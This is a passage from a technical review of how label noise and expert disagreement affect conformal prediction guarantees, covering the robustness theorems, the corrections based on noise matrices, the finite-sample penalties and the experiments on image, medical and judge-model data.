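The second condition holds if the model ranks the classes in the right order for every input and the score follows that ranking. No real model does this perfectly, so the theorem is an idealisation, although the model's probabilities can be wrong as long as their order is right.

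For the simplest kind of noise, a direct count gives the result without any condition on the ranking. Suppose that a share φ of the labels is replaced by a class drawn at random from all K, regardless of the input, and that the prediction sets contain S classes on average. A randomly drawn class is in the set with probability S/K. The recorded label is therefore in the set with probability (1−φ) × coverage + φS/K, which the ordinary guarantee keeps at or above 1−α. Rearranging gives

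coverage ≥ (1 − α − φS/K)/(1−φ).

The right-hand side is at least 1−α whenever S/K is at most 1−α. With ten classes and a 90% target, this kind of noise can push coverage below the target only if the sets contain more than nine classes on average. The developer can measure this average without clean labels.

### Conditions for numbers

When the model predicts a number, Einbinder and colleagues assume that the recorded value is the true value plus random noise. Their theorem has three conditions:

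- The noise is symmetric around zero and, for a given input, independent of the true value. Its size may differ between inputs.
- For each input, the true values have a symmetric distribution with a single peak.
- The prediction interval contains the median of that distribution.

If the distribution of true values has a single peak inside the interval, more true values lie just inside each end than just outside it. Symmetric noise is equally likely to push a value in either direction, so it moves more values out of the interval than into it. The interval therefore contains the recorded value less often than the true one, and a procedure that guarantees a given coverage rate for recorded values also guarantees at least that rate for true values.

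The argument can fail when the distribution has two peaks. If one peak lies just outside the interval, noise moves more values into the interval than out of it. Einbinder and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset with two sharp peaks. A smooth version of the error rate exceeded its target on the clean values, even though the noise was ordinary and symmetric.

### What the experiments found

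CIFAR-10H is a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated prediction sets using one annotator's label per photograph. About 5% of these labels differed from the majority vote. With a 90% target, the sets contained the majority label about 93% of the time, compared with 90% after calibration on the majority labels. The sets were also larger. For one photograph of a cat, the set grew from "cat" alone to "cat" and "dog".

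Coverage was 93%, so the true error rate was 7%, while the recorded rate was 10%. False errors therefore outnumbered hidden errors by about 3 in every 100 photographs.

A second experiment used synthetic data with ten classes. The team trained on 50,000 examples, calibrated on 5,000 and tested on another 5,000 with clean labels, over 100 random splits. They changed 5% of the labels in both the training and the calibration data, in one of three ways:

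- **Uniform flips.** A mislabelled example gets any of the other nine classes with equal probability. Coverage rose to about 94% for an ideal classifier, which knows the exact class probabilities, and a neural network showed a similar rise.
- **Confusions.** An example is more likely to get a class that the ideal classifier tends to confuse with the right one. Coverage again stayed above the target, although no theorem guarantees it here.
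- **Rare to common.** Examples of the rarest class get the label of the commonest one. Coverage fell below 90%.

The count from the previous section explains the first result. Changing 5% of labels to one of the other nine classes is the same as replacing 5.6% with a draw from all ten. If the sets contain two classes on average, the formula gives 94.1% coverage.

The third result is more worrying for medicine, where annotators can easily mistake a rare abnormality for a normal case. The training labels contained the same mistakes, so a model that had learned them well would give the common class a high probability on exactly the mislabelled examples. The wrong labels then get low scores and hide errors. By the total-variation bound, mislabelling 5% of examples cannot lower overall coverage by more than about 5 points, but the loss may fall mostly on the rare class, which could be the one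 that matters most. Coverage fell less with a score that adds the label's probability to those of all classes ranked above it.

Experiments with numerical labels gave similar results. In one, the model predicted the average attractiveness rating that about 200 people would give a photograph, but the calibration labels averaged only ten of those ratings. The intervals became wider and covered the full average more often than the 90% target. On synthetic data, coverage also stayed at or above the target when the noise was symmetric, or when it was skewed but averaged zero.

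Two kinds of noise lowered coverage below the target. One always shifted values upwards, which lowered coverage only if the training data contained the same shift. The other moved each value towards the overall average by a random amount, up to half the distance. This made the recorded values less varied than the true ones, so the intervals were too narrow even when the model had clean training data. An annotator who avoids extreme ratings would have much the same effect.

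Label noise can do harm that coverage does not measure. de Farias and de Castro (2025), in *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations*, studied a conformal method that returns an empty set when an input seems to belong to none of the known classes. In a test with handwritten digits, they trained the method only on the digits 0 to 5, so it should have returned an empty set for 6 to 9, and they replaced some of the training labels with random ones. Average coverage of the known digits almost never fell below the 95% target, but the first 10% of noise sharply reduced how often the method recognised an unknown digit.

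### Losses that come in degrees

The journal version by Einbinder and colleagues extends these results to conformal risk control. The loss is the share of objects in a photograph, or of pixels in an outline, that the prediction misses. For a photograph with several labels, their theorem assumes that each label is more likely to be right than wrong, that the prediction contains the most probable labels, that the input fully determines the clean labels, and that a given input always has the same number of recorded labels.

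Real annotators break some of these conditions, but the limit still held in the experiments. In one, volunteers labelled 117 photographs of everyday scenes and missed or wrongly added about 1.75 labels per photograph on average. The researchers calibrated on 105 of these photographs and tested on 40,000 with the dataset's original labels, and the average share of missed objects stayed within its limit. It also stayed within the limit for composite images made from CIFAR-100N photographs, where 40% of the photographs' original labels were wrong.

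Another test used outlines of gut polyps and flipped pixels between "polyp" and "background" with 10% probability. If a polyp fills a tenth of an image and any pixel can flip, half of the pixels labelled as polyp are really background. The prediction misses many of these scattered pixels, so the observed loss rises and the procedure picks a more cautious setting. The share of real polyp pixels that the predictions missed stayed below the target.

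When a model predicts numbers, label noise cannot lower the expected loss if the noise averages zero for every input and true value, and the loss is a convex function of the label (its graph never bends downwards). An upper limit on the expected loss with noisy labels therefore also holds for the true labels. This does not apply to ordinary coverage, because its loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the end of an interval and so is not convex.

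### Systems that answer less often

When a system can abstain, a more cautious certificate makes it answer less often. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested four judge models, which are language models that evaluate other models' outputs in place of a person. Each judge picks the better of two answers and abstains when it is too uncertain. Calibration on human preferences sets the uncertainty cut-off so that at most 10% of the judgments it gives are wrong. The researchers randomly flipped a share of the human preferences in the calibration data and left the test data clean. They tested the judges on three benchmarks, with 500 random splits each.

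In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test of their method, HG-CRC, with a small language model that answers school science questions. The limit was again 10%. The table compares both tests with the formula for the observed error. By that formula, the observed error stays at or below α only if the true error rate is at most (α−η)/(1−2η).

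| Labels flipped | True error rate allowed by the formula | SCOPE: true error rate, all 12 combinations | SCOPE: answer rate, one judge | HG-CRC: true error rate | HG-CRC: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 9.8–10.0% | 89.1% | 7.0% | 84.9% |
| 1% | 9.2% | – | – | 6.5% | 83.0% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 4.6–5.6% | 66.8% | 2.8% | 56.6% |
| 10% | 0% | 0.3–2.2% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 8.5% |
| 15% | None | 0–0.8% | 0% | – | – |

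(The column for one judge refers to Qwen2.5-14B on RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between answers.)

SCOPE matches the formula closely at 5%. At 10%, flipped labels alone use up the error allowance, so only a perfect judge could meet the limit reliably. The few remaining answers come from splits where, by chance, few flips fell on the comparisons the judge was most certain about. HG-CRC's error rates are lower because its calibration also allows for an unlucky calibration set.

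The result reported for HG-CRC seems to describe a simpler method with a single threshold. The row without flips is identical to the paper's results for that method, whereas HG-CRC itself answered only 47.8% of these questions. Even without flips, the error rate exceeded 10% in 11% of the random splits, although the stated allowance was 5%. Flipping 1% of the labels reduced this share to 6%, and flipping 5% reduced it to zero.

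Both teams see this as a good way to fail, since the system abstains instead of giving unreliable answers. But a developer who sees a low answer rate cannot tell whether the model or the labels are poor. The loss of answers also grows quickly as the error limit gets stricter. With a limit of 1%, if 0.5% of the labels are flipped, the true error rate has to be about 0.5%, and flipping 1% rules out any answers when the calibration set is large. By comparison, a single annotator of simple photographs was wrong about 5% of the time.

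### When the mistakes follow the model

Einbinder and colleagues concluded in 2022 that "a user should feel safe deploying conformal prediction even with noisy labels", apart from unusual cases such as adversarial noise. The evidence supports this for labelling mistakes unrelated to the model's answer. In the SCOPE test, for example, a label was equally likely to be flipped whether the judge had been right or wrong.

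To drop that assumption, let h be the chance that an annotator accepts a wrong answer and f the chance that the annotator rejects a right one. The observed error is then r(1−h) + (1−r)f. It is lower than the true error rate whenever

rh > (1−r)f.

At a true error rate of 1%, h has to be more than 99 times as large as f. This can happen because f can be close to zero, for example when an annotator sees the model's answer first and only has to confirm or change it. A tired or trusting annotator will confirm nearly all the right answers and some of the wrong ones.

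Suppose such annotators accept 30% of the wrong answers and make no other mistakes. The observed error rate is then 70% of the true rate, so a system with a limit of 10% can have a true error rate of 14.3%, even though only 4.3% of the labels are wrong. If the same share of labels were flipped at random, the formula would limit the true error rate to 6.3%. The problem can't be detected from the answer rate either, because hiding errors makes the system answer more often.

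Annotators can also share a model's mistakes without seeing its answers. On CIFAR-10H, the model agreed with 93% of the majority labels and 90% of the single annotators' labels. If the annotators' mistakes, about 5% of the labels, had been unrelated to the model's, the second figure should have been a little over 88%. The smaller drop suggests that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs, although the difference is small and the published figures are rounded.

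Reference answers can also pick up a model's mistakes when experts use AI tools to solve the problems, as Chandra and colleagues report some of theirs did. If an expert overlooks a tool's mistake, it becomes part of the reference answer, and a later model that makes the same mistake gets full marks. A judge model that misses the same failures as the system it marks creates the same problem on a larger scale.

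Rechecking only the recorded failures can make a certificate too lenient, because it removes false failures but leaves every overlooked failure in place. This partial check is a natural choice because recorded failures are few and many turn out to be false. In the earlier example, 10,000 cases included 100 real failures, and 198 correct outputs were marked as failures. If the annotators also overlooked half of the real failures, the record would contain 248 failures, or 2.5%, which is far too cautious. A careful recheck of those 248 would leave only 50, and an exact binomial test would then certify a failure rate below 0.7% for a system that fails on 1% of cases.

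## Can the right threshold be recovered from noisy labels?

A developer who knows how the labels go wrong can often calculate the threshold that clean labels would have given, without knowing which labels are wrong. In experiments, this correction shrinks oversized prediction sets to nearly their normal size. But it also removes the safety margin that random mistakes create, so if the developer overestimates the noise, the true error rate can rise above its target.

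### Uniform noise

The simplest case is the uniform noise of the previous section, which replaces a share φ of the labels with classes drawn at random from all K. Some replacements are correct by chance, so with ten classes and φ = 20%, only 18% of the labels are wrong.

Penso, Goldberger and Fetaya (2025), in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels*, derive a correction for this noise. For any threshold q, let C(q) be the coverage of the clean labels, N(q) the coverage of the recorded labels and S(q) the average number of classes in a prediction set. By the count in the previous section,

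N(q) = (1−φ) · C(q) + φ · S(q)/K,

and solving for the clean coverage gives

C(q) = (N(q) − φ · S(q)/K)/(1−φ).

The developer can estimate every term on the right-hand side. N(q) is the share of calibration scores up to q, and S(q) depends only on the inputs and the model. The noise rate φ has to come from another source.

Suppose there are ten classes, φ is 20%, and the sets that cover 90% of the clean labels contain 1.5 classes on average. These sets cover 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 15% = 75% of the recorded labels. The right threshold is therefore the 75th percentile of the recorded scores.

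Ordinary calibration would use the 90th percentile, so the sets would have to contain 90% of the calibration labels. The untouched labels make up only 80%, so at least another 10% must come from the 20% that were drawn at random. The sets must therefore contain at least half of the random labels, which requires them to include at least half of all classes on average. With 1,000 classes, Penso and colleagues found an average of 503 classes per set without the correction and 17 with it.

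A developer can find the corrected threshold by going through the calibration scores from lowest to highest and stopping at the first one whose estimated clean coverage reaches 1−α. The estimate is a difference between two rising curves, so it can fall slightly as the threshold rises, and more than one threshold may give the same estimated coverage. Penso and colleagues found that the choice between them hardly matters in practice.

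### Noise that depends on the class

Annotators usually confuse some classes more than others. For each true class, a noise matrix P gives the probability of each recorded class. The correction still works if the recorded label depends on the input only through its true class.

Suppose annotators record 20% of malignant lesions as benign and 5% of benign lesions as malignant. In the calibration data, 7.65% of all photographs have the recorded label "malignant" and a prediction set that contains "malignant". Another 10.35% have the recorded label "benign" and a set that contains "malignant". Let x be the share of photographs that show a malignant lesion and have "malignant" in the set, and y the share that show a benign lesion and have "malignant" in the set. Then

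0.80x + 0.05y = 7.65%,
0.20x + 0.95y = 10.35%.

The solution is x = 9% and y = 9%. If 10% of the lesions are malignant, the sets contain the right label for 90% of the malignant lesions. The estimate from the uncorrected records would be only 61%, because many of the photographs recorded as malignant show benign lesions.

Repeating this for every class and adding up the correct cases gives the overall clean coverage. Penso and colleagues write this as a single matrix formula. Let M(q) be a table that gives, for each pair of classes, how often the set contains the first while the recorded label is the second. Multiplying M(q) by the inverse of P gives the same table for clean labels, and the sum of its diagonal is C(q).

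The inverse has to exist, but it does not if annotators cannot tell two classes apart and so label both in the same way. If they can barely tell the classes apart, the inverse exists but greatly magnifies sampling errors.

### The finite-sample penalty

The formulas are exact for a whole population, but a developer has only n calibration examples. Ordinary conformal prediction handles this through the ranking argument, which needs a threshold at a fixed rank. The rank of the corrected threshold depends on the data, so the argument does not apply to it. To keep a guarantee, the developer has to aim for coverage of 1 − α + Δ, where the penalty Δ allows for estimation errors.

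Penso and colleagues derive Δ from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits the error of a whole estimated distribution at once. The probability that the estimate is off by more than d at any score is at most 2·exp(−2nd²). Their correction uses two estimated curves, N(q) and S(q)/K. If both are within d of the truth, the estimate of C(q) is within d(1+φ)/(1−φ). With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, the error is therefore at most

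Δ = (1+φ)/(1−φ) · √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

With 5,000 examples, φ = 20% and δ = 0.1%, the penalty is 4.3 percentage points, so a developer who needs 90% coverage must aim for 94.3%. Strict targets require far more data: with α = 1%, it takes more than about 93,000 examples to bring the penalty below one point, and with fewer, the guaranteed sets contain every class.

Earlier methods pay a penalty that grows with the number of classes. The contamination-robust method of Clarkson and colleagues accepts any known, invertible noise matrix, so it estimates separate score distributions for the examples recorded under each class. If the classes are equally common, each estimate uses only n/K examples. For uniform noise, the penalty then works out at almost exactly

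2φ/(1−φ) · (K−1)/K · √(πK/n).

*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2023) presents a similar method, with a penalty that depends on the number of examples in the rarest recorded class. Penso and colleagues avoid this dependence because uniform noise requires only two curves, and all n examples contribute to both.

The table gives average set sizes from their experiments with φ = 20% and a 90% target. Brackets show the penalty in percentage points.

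| Dataset | Classes | Calibration images | Clean labels | No correction | Correction without penalty | Penso and colleagues | Sesia and colleagues | Clarkson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 (4.3) | 1.5 (5.9) | 1.2 (3.6) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 10,000 | 6.5 | 50.5 | 6.4 | 9.0 (3.0) | 100 (16.3) | 25.7 (8.8) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 5,000 | 14.9 | 99.7 | 14.0 | 22.6 (4.3) | 200 (38.2) | 200 (17.6) |
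| ImageNet | 1,000 | 25,000 | 16.6 | 502.6 | 16.7 | 20.9 (1.9) | 1,000 (46.6) | 1,000 (17.7) |

A penalty above 10 points raises the target above 100%, so the sets contain every class. Without a penalty, average coverage was between 89.3% and 90.1%, so all three penalties are much larger than these datasets needed. A developer who leaves the penalty out will probably get close to the target but has no guarantee of reaching it.

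The penalties in the last two columns give guarantees that hold on average over calibration sets, while the penalty from Penso and colleagues gives one that holds for the specific calibration set in use, with probability 1−δ. Their penalty is therefore nonzero even without noise, and with ten classes it is larger than Clarkson's.

The newer guarantee loses its advantage when the noise is not uniform. In the doctoral thesis *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, Penso (2025) proves a penalty for general noise matrices that is roughly proportional to K. With ten classes, 5,000 examples and φ = 20%, the penalty exceeds 40 points. Penso calls this guarantee ineffective but reports that the correction works well without it. On CIFAR-100, with two kinds of non-uniform noise, prediction sets averaged about 6.5 classes, the same as with clean labels, and coverage was 90%.

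### Two methods for known noise matrices

The methods of Sesia and colleagues and of Clarkson and colleagues compute essentially the same corrected threshold as the matrix formula. Penso and colleagues point out that both methods use the matrix in the opposite direction, with entries that give the probability of each true class given the recorded class. The developer therefore also needs to know how common each class is among the clean labels.

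Sesia and colleagues define a coverage inflation factor for each class k and threshold t. It is the share of true class-k examples whose score for k is at most t, minus the same share among examples recorded as k. If each class has its own threshold, the true coverage of class k is at least 1−α plus the average inflation factor at that threshold. If no scores are tied, the true coverage exceeds this bound by at most 1/(n_k+1), where n_k is the number of examples recorded as k. In the lesion example, the factor for "malignant" is 90% − 61%, or 29 percentage points.

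This result holds for any noise, as long as the examples are independent. The method uses the noise model only when it estimates the factor to correct the threshold. It can then give a separate guarantee for each class, which is valuable when a rare class matters most. Sesia and colleagues also provide versions for overall coverage and for a specific calibration set. Clarkson and colleagues guarantee only overall coverage, averaged over calibration sets.

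A variant by Sesia and colleagues uses the lower of the corrected and uncorrected thresholds, which requires extra assumptions. With 1,000 classes, it reduced the sets from all 1,000 classes to 503, the same size that ordinary calibration gives.

On CIFAR-10H, where a single annotator's label is wrong about 5% of the time, Sesia and colleagues obtained smaller prediction sets than ordinary calibration while keeping coverage at or above 90%. Clarkson and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, which has labels from three different people for each of 50,000 photographs. They calibrated on 10,000 of the photographs with a 90% coverage target.

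| Recorded label | Share wrong | Coverage, uncorrected | Set size, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Set size, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three | 9.0% | 94.0% | 2.00 | 89.9% | 1.55 |
| First annotator | 17.2% | 97.3% | 3.00 | 90.2% | 1.67 |
| Second annotator | 18.1% | 97.7% | 3.18 | 90.3% | 1.66 |
| Third annotator | 17.6% | 97.3% | 3.04 | 89.8% | 1.64 |
| A wrong label wherever there is one | 40.2% | 99.0% | 5.47 | 91.7% | 2.19 |

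These results are good given that human mistakes do not follow the noise model exactly. But the noise matrix came from comparing the recorded labels with clean ones across the dataset, and a developer with that many clean labels could calibrate on them instead.

The methods also helped on survey data from California in *When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026). With 20% contamination, Clarkson's method brought coverage closer to the 90% target, from 93.1% to 90.7%, and reduced the average set size from 1.54 to 1.47. Sesia's method raised the coverage of the worst-covered class at all three noise levels tested and produced smaller sets at the two higher levels. The paper contrasts these methods with trimming, which discards calibration examples that look unusual. Trimming by the inputs alone cannot identify wrong labels when the noise leaves the inputs unchanged.

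### What happens when the noise estimate is wrong

In the example with ten classes, the developer assumed φ = 20% and set the threshold at the 75th percentile of the recorded scores. If the true rate is only 10%, then the coverage C of the clean label satisfies 75% = 0.9 × C + 0.1 × 15%, so C is about 82%. The sets miss the clean label 18% of the time, nearly twice the 10% target. Ordinary calibration, with no correction, would have kept coverage above 90%.

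In general, assuming a rate φ′ when the true rate is φ changes the clean coverage from 1−α to

1 − α − (φ′−φ)/(1−φ) · (1 − α − S/K).

When the sets contain only a small share of the classes, overestimating the noise rate by one percentage point lowers coverage by roughly one point. This matters most for strict targets. With α = 1% and the same set size, a developer who assumes 20% noise when the true rate is 19% gets an error rate of about 2%, double the target. The noise estimate therefore has to be accurate to within a fraction of α, however large φ is.

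In the example, the developer would not detect the mistake with a test set labelled by the same annotators, because coverage of the recorded labels would be 75%, as expected.

Underestimating the noise is much safer than overestimating it, because part of the margin stays in place. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found the same pattern for models that predict numbers. With the right noise level, the corrected intervals were close to those from clean labels. Assuming too little noise made the corrected intervals too wide, and assuming too much made them too narrow.

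A developer who is unsure of the noise rate should therefore enter a lower limit for it in the correction, where an upper limit is dangerous. Clarkson and colleagues suggest an upper limit as a worst case, but their advice concerns the penalty, which grows with the noise.

Confusing two definitions of the noise rate can cause the same problem. With two classes, replacing 20% of the labels with random draws makes only 10% of them wrong. A developer who reads "20%" as the share of wrong labels would assume twice the actual noise. Penso had to convert the published CIFAR-10N noise rates for this reason.

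### Estimating the noise rate

The most direct way to estimate the noise is to obtain clean labels for some of the already labeled examples and count how many differ from the recorded labels. If 18% of labels are wrong, the standard error of the estimated noise rate is 2.7 percentage points with 200 such examples, 1.2 points with 1,000 and 0.6 points with 4,000. An error of 1.2 points is tolerable for a 90% target, but overestimating the noise by that much would more than double a 1% error rate.

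The clean labels can also come from different examples than the recorded labels. Under uniform noise, a model with accuracy A on clean labels matches a fraction (1−φ)A + φ/K of the recorded labels. A developer can measure both agreement rates on examples kept out of training and solve for φ.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, tested how many labels are needed to estimate the noise rate. Their task was to pick out examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, with at most 10% wrong picks on average. They estimated a true noise rate of 10% from 50 to 1,000 clean labels and 200 to 2,000 noisy labels in each of four classes. They then ran the selection with either the best estimate or a 95% lower confidence limit. Both kept the share of wrong picks below 10% for every combination of sample sizes. With the lower limit, the number of correct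 picks rose as clean labels were added.

They also entered fixed values from 5% to the true rate of 10%. The limit held for every value, and values closer to the true rate gave a larger number of correct picks. They did not test values above the true rate, which are the ones that can break the guarantee.

Some methods estimate the noise matrix from noisy labels alone, while training the model. Penso and colleagues consider these estimates accurate enough for medical images. However, the methods need additional assumptions, because the same data could come from careless annotators labeling clearly distinct classes or careful annotators labeling overlapping ones.

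Another approach is to clean the calibration labels first and then calibrate as usual. *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) reduced the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9% in a dataset that Sesia and colleagues had used. The prediction sets became smaller at every calibration set size, and coverage stayed above 90%. Cleaning is risky if the rule discards labels because they disagree with the model under test, since some of those disagreements are real model errors.

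### Noise that depends on the input

A noise matrix can represent how often annotators confuse cats with dogs, but not that they do so mainly in blurred photographs. If the model also does poorly on those photographs, the correction is too large.

In the example with ten classes, 18% of labels are wrong, and under uniform noise the prediction sets contain about 7% of the wrong labels. Suppose instead that annotators make mistakes similar to the model's, so that the sets contain 30% of the wrong labels. At the corrected threshold, the sets cover 75% of all recorded labels, so clean coverage C satisfies 75% = 0.82 × C + 0.18 × 30%, assuming that the sets cover clean labels equally well whether or not the recorded label is wrong. Clean coverage is then about 85%, even though the developer entered the right noise rate.

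The CIFAR-10N results may show signs of this. In Clarkson and colleagues' synthetic tests with uniform noise, corrected coverage was about 91.5%, roughly the 90% target plus the penalty. For single annotators on CIFAR-10N, the penalty should be about 2 points, yet coverage was only around 90%. If the method included the penalty there, shared mistakes could explain the shortfall of about 2 points.

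Information about how each label was produced can help recover the right threshold. *Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Labels* (Feldman, Bates and Romano, 2026) studies privileged information, meaning features that are available for the labelled data but not for new inputs, such as an annotator's experience or the time spent on a label. Suppose inexperienced annotators labelled most of the difficult scans, and the developer knows which of their labels are unusable. Discarding those labels leaves difficult scans underrepresented, and the developer can correct for this by giving the remaining difficult scans more weight.

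The original version of this method guarantees coverage if the weights are accurate. Feldman and colleagues show that it can remain valid even when the weights are poor. They also propose a method that uses no weights and instead replaces corrupted labels with imputed ones that are as uncertain as real labels would be. Imputing only the most likely value would make the labels look too predictable and the prediction sets too small. Combining methods gives valid results as long as at least one of the methods is valid. This protects against a single wrong assumption, but the developer must still have recorded the extra information when collecting the labels.

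### Selecting examples with noisy labels

Sometimes a developer wants a list of trustworthy outputs instead of a prediction set for each input. For example, a laboratory may want to pick promising drug candidates, or a company may want to accept only automatic labels that are likely to be right. The usual guarantee limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of wrong picks on the list.

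Yu and colleagues found that an existing method lost more than 20% of its power to find good candidates when they added random errors with a mean of zero to the recorded values. When the errors instead raised the recorded values by 0.5 on average, bad candidates looked good and the false discovery rate rose well above its guaranteed limit.

Their correction selects every example whose uncertainty is below a cut-off and estimates how many of the model's predictions on those examples are wrong. Under uniform noise at rate φ with K classes, the share that appears wrong according to the recorded labels is (1−φ) times the true share plus φ(1−1/K). With ten classes, φ = 20% and a 10% limit on the true share, the developer can accept a selection in which 26% of the recorded labels disagree with the model.

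For other noise, the method weights each recorded disagreement by the probability that the model's label is wrong for that input, divided by the probability that the recorded label differs from the model's label. Calculating this weight requires good estimates of the class probabilities. In ordinary conformal prediction, a poor model only makes the sets larger, but here poor probabilities can invalidate the guarantee. The proofs also apply only in the limit of large samples.

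In a test on CIFAR-10H, the team assumed uniform noise even though human mistakes are not uniform. The false discovery rate stayed within the 5% limit for calibration sets of 500 to 9,500 images, and the method found more correct labels than one that ignored the noise.

### Labels that arrive one at a time

Online conformal prediction updates its threshold after each new label, raising it after a miss and lowering it slightly after a hit, so that the long-run error rate approaches α. With noisy labels, these updates move the recorded error rate, rather than the true one, towards α.

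*Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects this for uniform noise with a known rate. Its modified loss function has the same average as the usual loss on clean labels. In effect, the update counts each recorded result as

(miss − φ(1 − s/K))/(1−φ)

misses, where "miss" is 1 or 0 and s is the number of classes in the set. With ten classes, φ = 20% and a set of one class, a recorded miss counts as 1.025 misses and a recorded hit as −0.225. Single updates are noisier than before, but on average they equal the true error rate. The gap between actual and target coverage shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. The paper leaves other types of noise and unknown noise rates to future work.

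### Noise added on purpose

The developer knows the exact noise rate when a program adds the noise, as in local differential privacy, where people randomise their own data before sending it to an organisation they do not trust. The privacy loss, here called ρ, limits how much the recorded label reveals. No recorded label may be more than e^ρ times as likely under one true label as under another.

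The standard method, randomised response, keeps the true label with probability e^ρ/(K−1+e^ρ) and otherwise reports one of the other classes at random. This is uniform noise with

φ = K/(K−1+e^ρ).

With eight classes, φ rises from 13% at ρ = 4 to 82% at ρ = 1. For 5,000 examples and δ = 0.1%, the penalty rises from 3.7 to 30 points over the same range, which is too large for any useful guarantee at a 90% target. Strong privacy therefore requires a very large calibration set.

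*Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (Penso, Goldberger and colleagues, 2025) tested this on medical images with ρ = 4 and a 90% target. For kidney cells in eight categories, with roughly 24,000 calibration images, prediction sets averaged 5.58 classes with both the private and the true labels. Adding the penalty raised the average to 5.76. For CT images of organs in eleven classes, with about 2,500 calibration images, the penalty raised the average from 2.30 to 3.35 and coverage to 95%.

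They also propose a version in which people keep both the image and the label private. Each person computes their own example's score and gives a randomised yes-or-no answer to whether that score is below a proposed threshold. The organisation narrows down the threshold by asking a new group of people at each step. The penalty no longer depends on the number of classes, but this version needs roughly 100,000 people or more to do better than randomising labels.

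The privacy formula describes only the noise that the program adds. If a doctor recorded some wrong diagnoses before the program randomised the labels, the correction recovers the threshold for the doctor's labels rather than for the true diagnoses.

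## What does the guarantee mean when experts disagree about the right label?

The corrections in the previous section assume that every example has one clean label, which annotators sometimes miss. For example, if a clerk records "benign" although the biopsy found a malignant growth, rereading the biopsy report will reveal the error. But suppose ten competent dermatologists study the same photograph, and six call the lesion benign and four call it atypical. Because the image is ambiguous, ten more dermatologists would probably split in a similar way, and their opinions would only measure the split more precisely.

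For an ambiguous image, "the set covers the true label" can mean that the set contains the majority label, that it contains the label of a randomly chosen expert, or that the output describes the whole distribution of opinion. The table compares several outputs under each meaning for the photograph with the 6–4 split.

| Output | Contains the majority vote | Chance of containing a random expert's label | Describes the split |
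|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Yes | 60% | No |
| Atypical | No | 40% | No |
| Benign, atypical | Yes | 100% | No |
| "50–70% of experts would say benign, the rest atypical" | – | – | Yes |

*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) uses "voted coverage" for the rate at which sets contain the experts' majority label, and "aggregated coverage" for the rate at which they contain a random expert's label. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose experts split 6–4 on every photograph, and the sets contain only the majority label on 90% of photographs and are empty on the rest. Voted coverage is then 90%, but aggregated coverage is 54% (60% of 90%).

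Aggregated coverage gives more protection in the other direction, because a set that misses the vote on such a photograph also misses the labels of at least six experts in ten. So if the error rate for a random expert's label is at most 10%, the error rate for the vote is at most 10%/0.6, or 16.7%.

### Whose opinion the labels represent

Calibrating for a random expert's label requires only one label per image, from a randomly chosen expert. That label is a draw from the distribution of expert opinion, so ordinary conformal prediction on such labels guarantees aggregated coverage of 1−α. The calibration on single CIFAR-10H annotators was too cautious for the majority vote but about right for the label of another random annotator.

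Experts often give more than one label. Dermatologists, for example, typically list several possible conditions in order of plausibility. To turn these lists into probabilities, Stutz and colleagues give each condition one point divided by its rank, and conditions that share a rank split the points. Suppose one dermatologist puts eczema first, with psoriasis and ringworm tied for second, and another names only psoriasis. Eczema then gets 1 point, psoriasis 1.25 and ringworm 0.25, which makes their probabilities 40%, 50% and 10%.

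A different rule for combining expert opinions would give different probabilities, and the guarantee would then apply to those. Stutz and colleagues argue that relying on such a rule adds no assumption, because majority voting is also one, and most developers use it without saying so. They also point out that calibrating on expert opinions cannot guarantee coverage of a patient's actual condition if nobody ever observes it.

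### Monte Carlo conformal prediction

When each example has several opinions, using only one of them wastes information and makes the threshold depend on which one was drawn. Monte Carlo conformal prediction, the method of Stutz and colleagues, uses more of them:

1. Combine the opinions on each of the n calibration examples into a probability for each label.
2. Draw m labels for each example from these probabilities.
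3. Compute the scores of all mn pairs of example and label, and rank them from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at rank ⌈(1−α)m(n+1)⌉ as the threshold.
5. Build prediction sets from this threshold as usual.

With nine photographs, ten draws each and α = 20%, the threshold is the 80th of 90 scores.

If m is 1, this is ordinary conformal prediction. If m is larger, each calibration photograph appears m times but the new one appears only once, so the examples are no longer exchangeable. Ninety scores from nine photographs also carry much less information than ninety scores from ninety photographs.

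Stutz and colleagues handle this dependence with p-values. In one round of draws, each calibration example has one label. The p-value of a candidate label for the new input is the share of scores at least as high as the candidate's, counting the candidate itself. Ordinary conformal prediction admits the candidate if its p-value exceeds α. Using the rank in step 4 is equivalent to applying this test to the average of the candidate's p-values from all m rounds.

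This average can fall to α or below more often than a single p-value can. Let q be the probability that the average for the new example's label is at most α, so that the set misses the label. A single p-value is at most t with probability at most t, for any t between 0 and 1. Its mean over any event of probability q is therefore at least q/2, the mean of the lowest fraction q of a uniform distribution on 0 to 1. The same bound holds for the average of the p-values. When the set misses the label, that average is at most α, so q/2 ≤ α and the error rate is at most 2α.

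In experiments, the error rate is usually close to α. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026), which uses the method whenever an input has several labels, notes the same gap between theory and practice. A developer who needs a proven limit has several options:

| Variant | Proven aggregated coverage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One draw per example | 1−α | Threshold depends more on the draw |
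| Several draws, average p-value | 1−2α | Weaker guarantee |
| Several draws, average p-value, extra data split | (1−α)(1−δ) | Needs many more examples |
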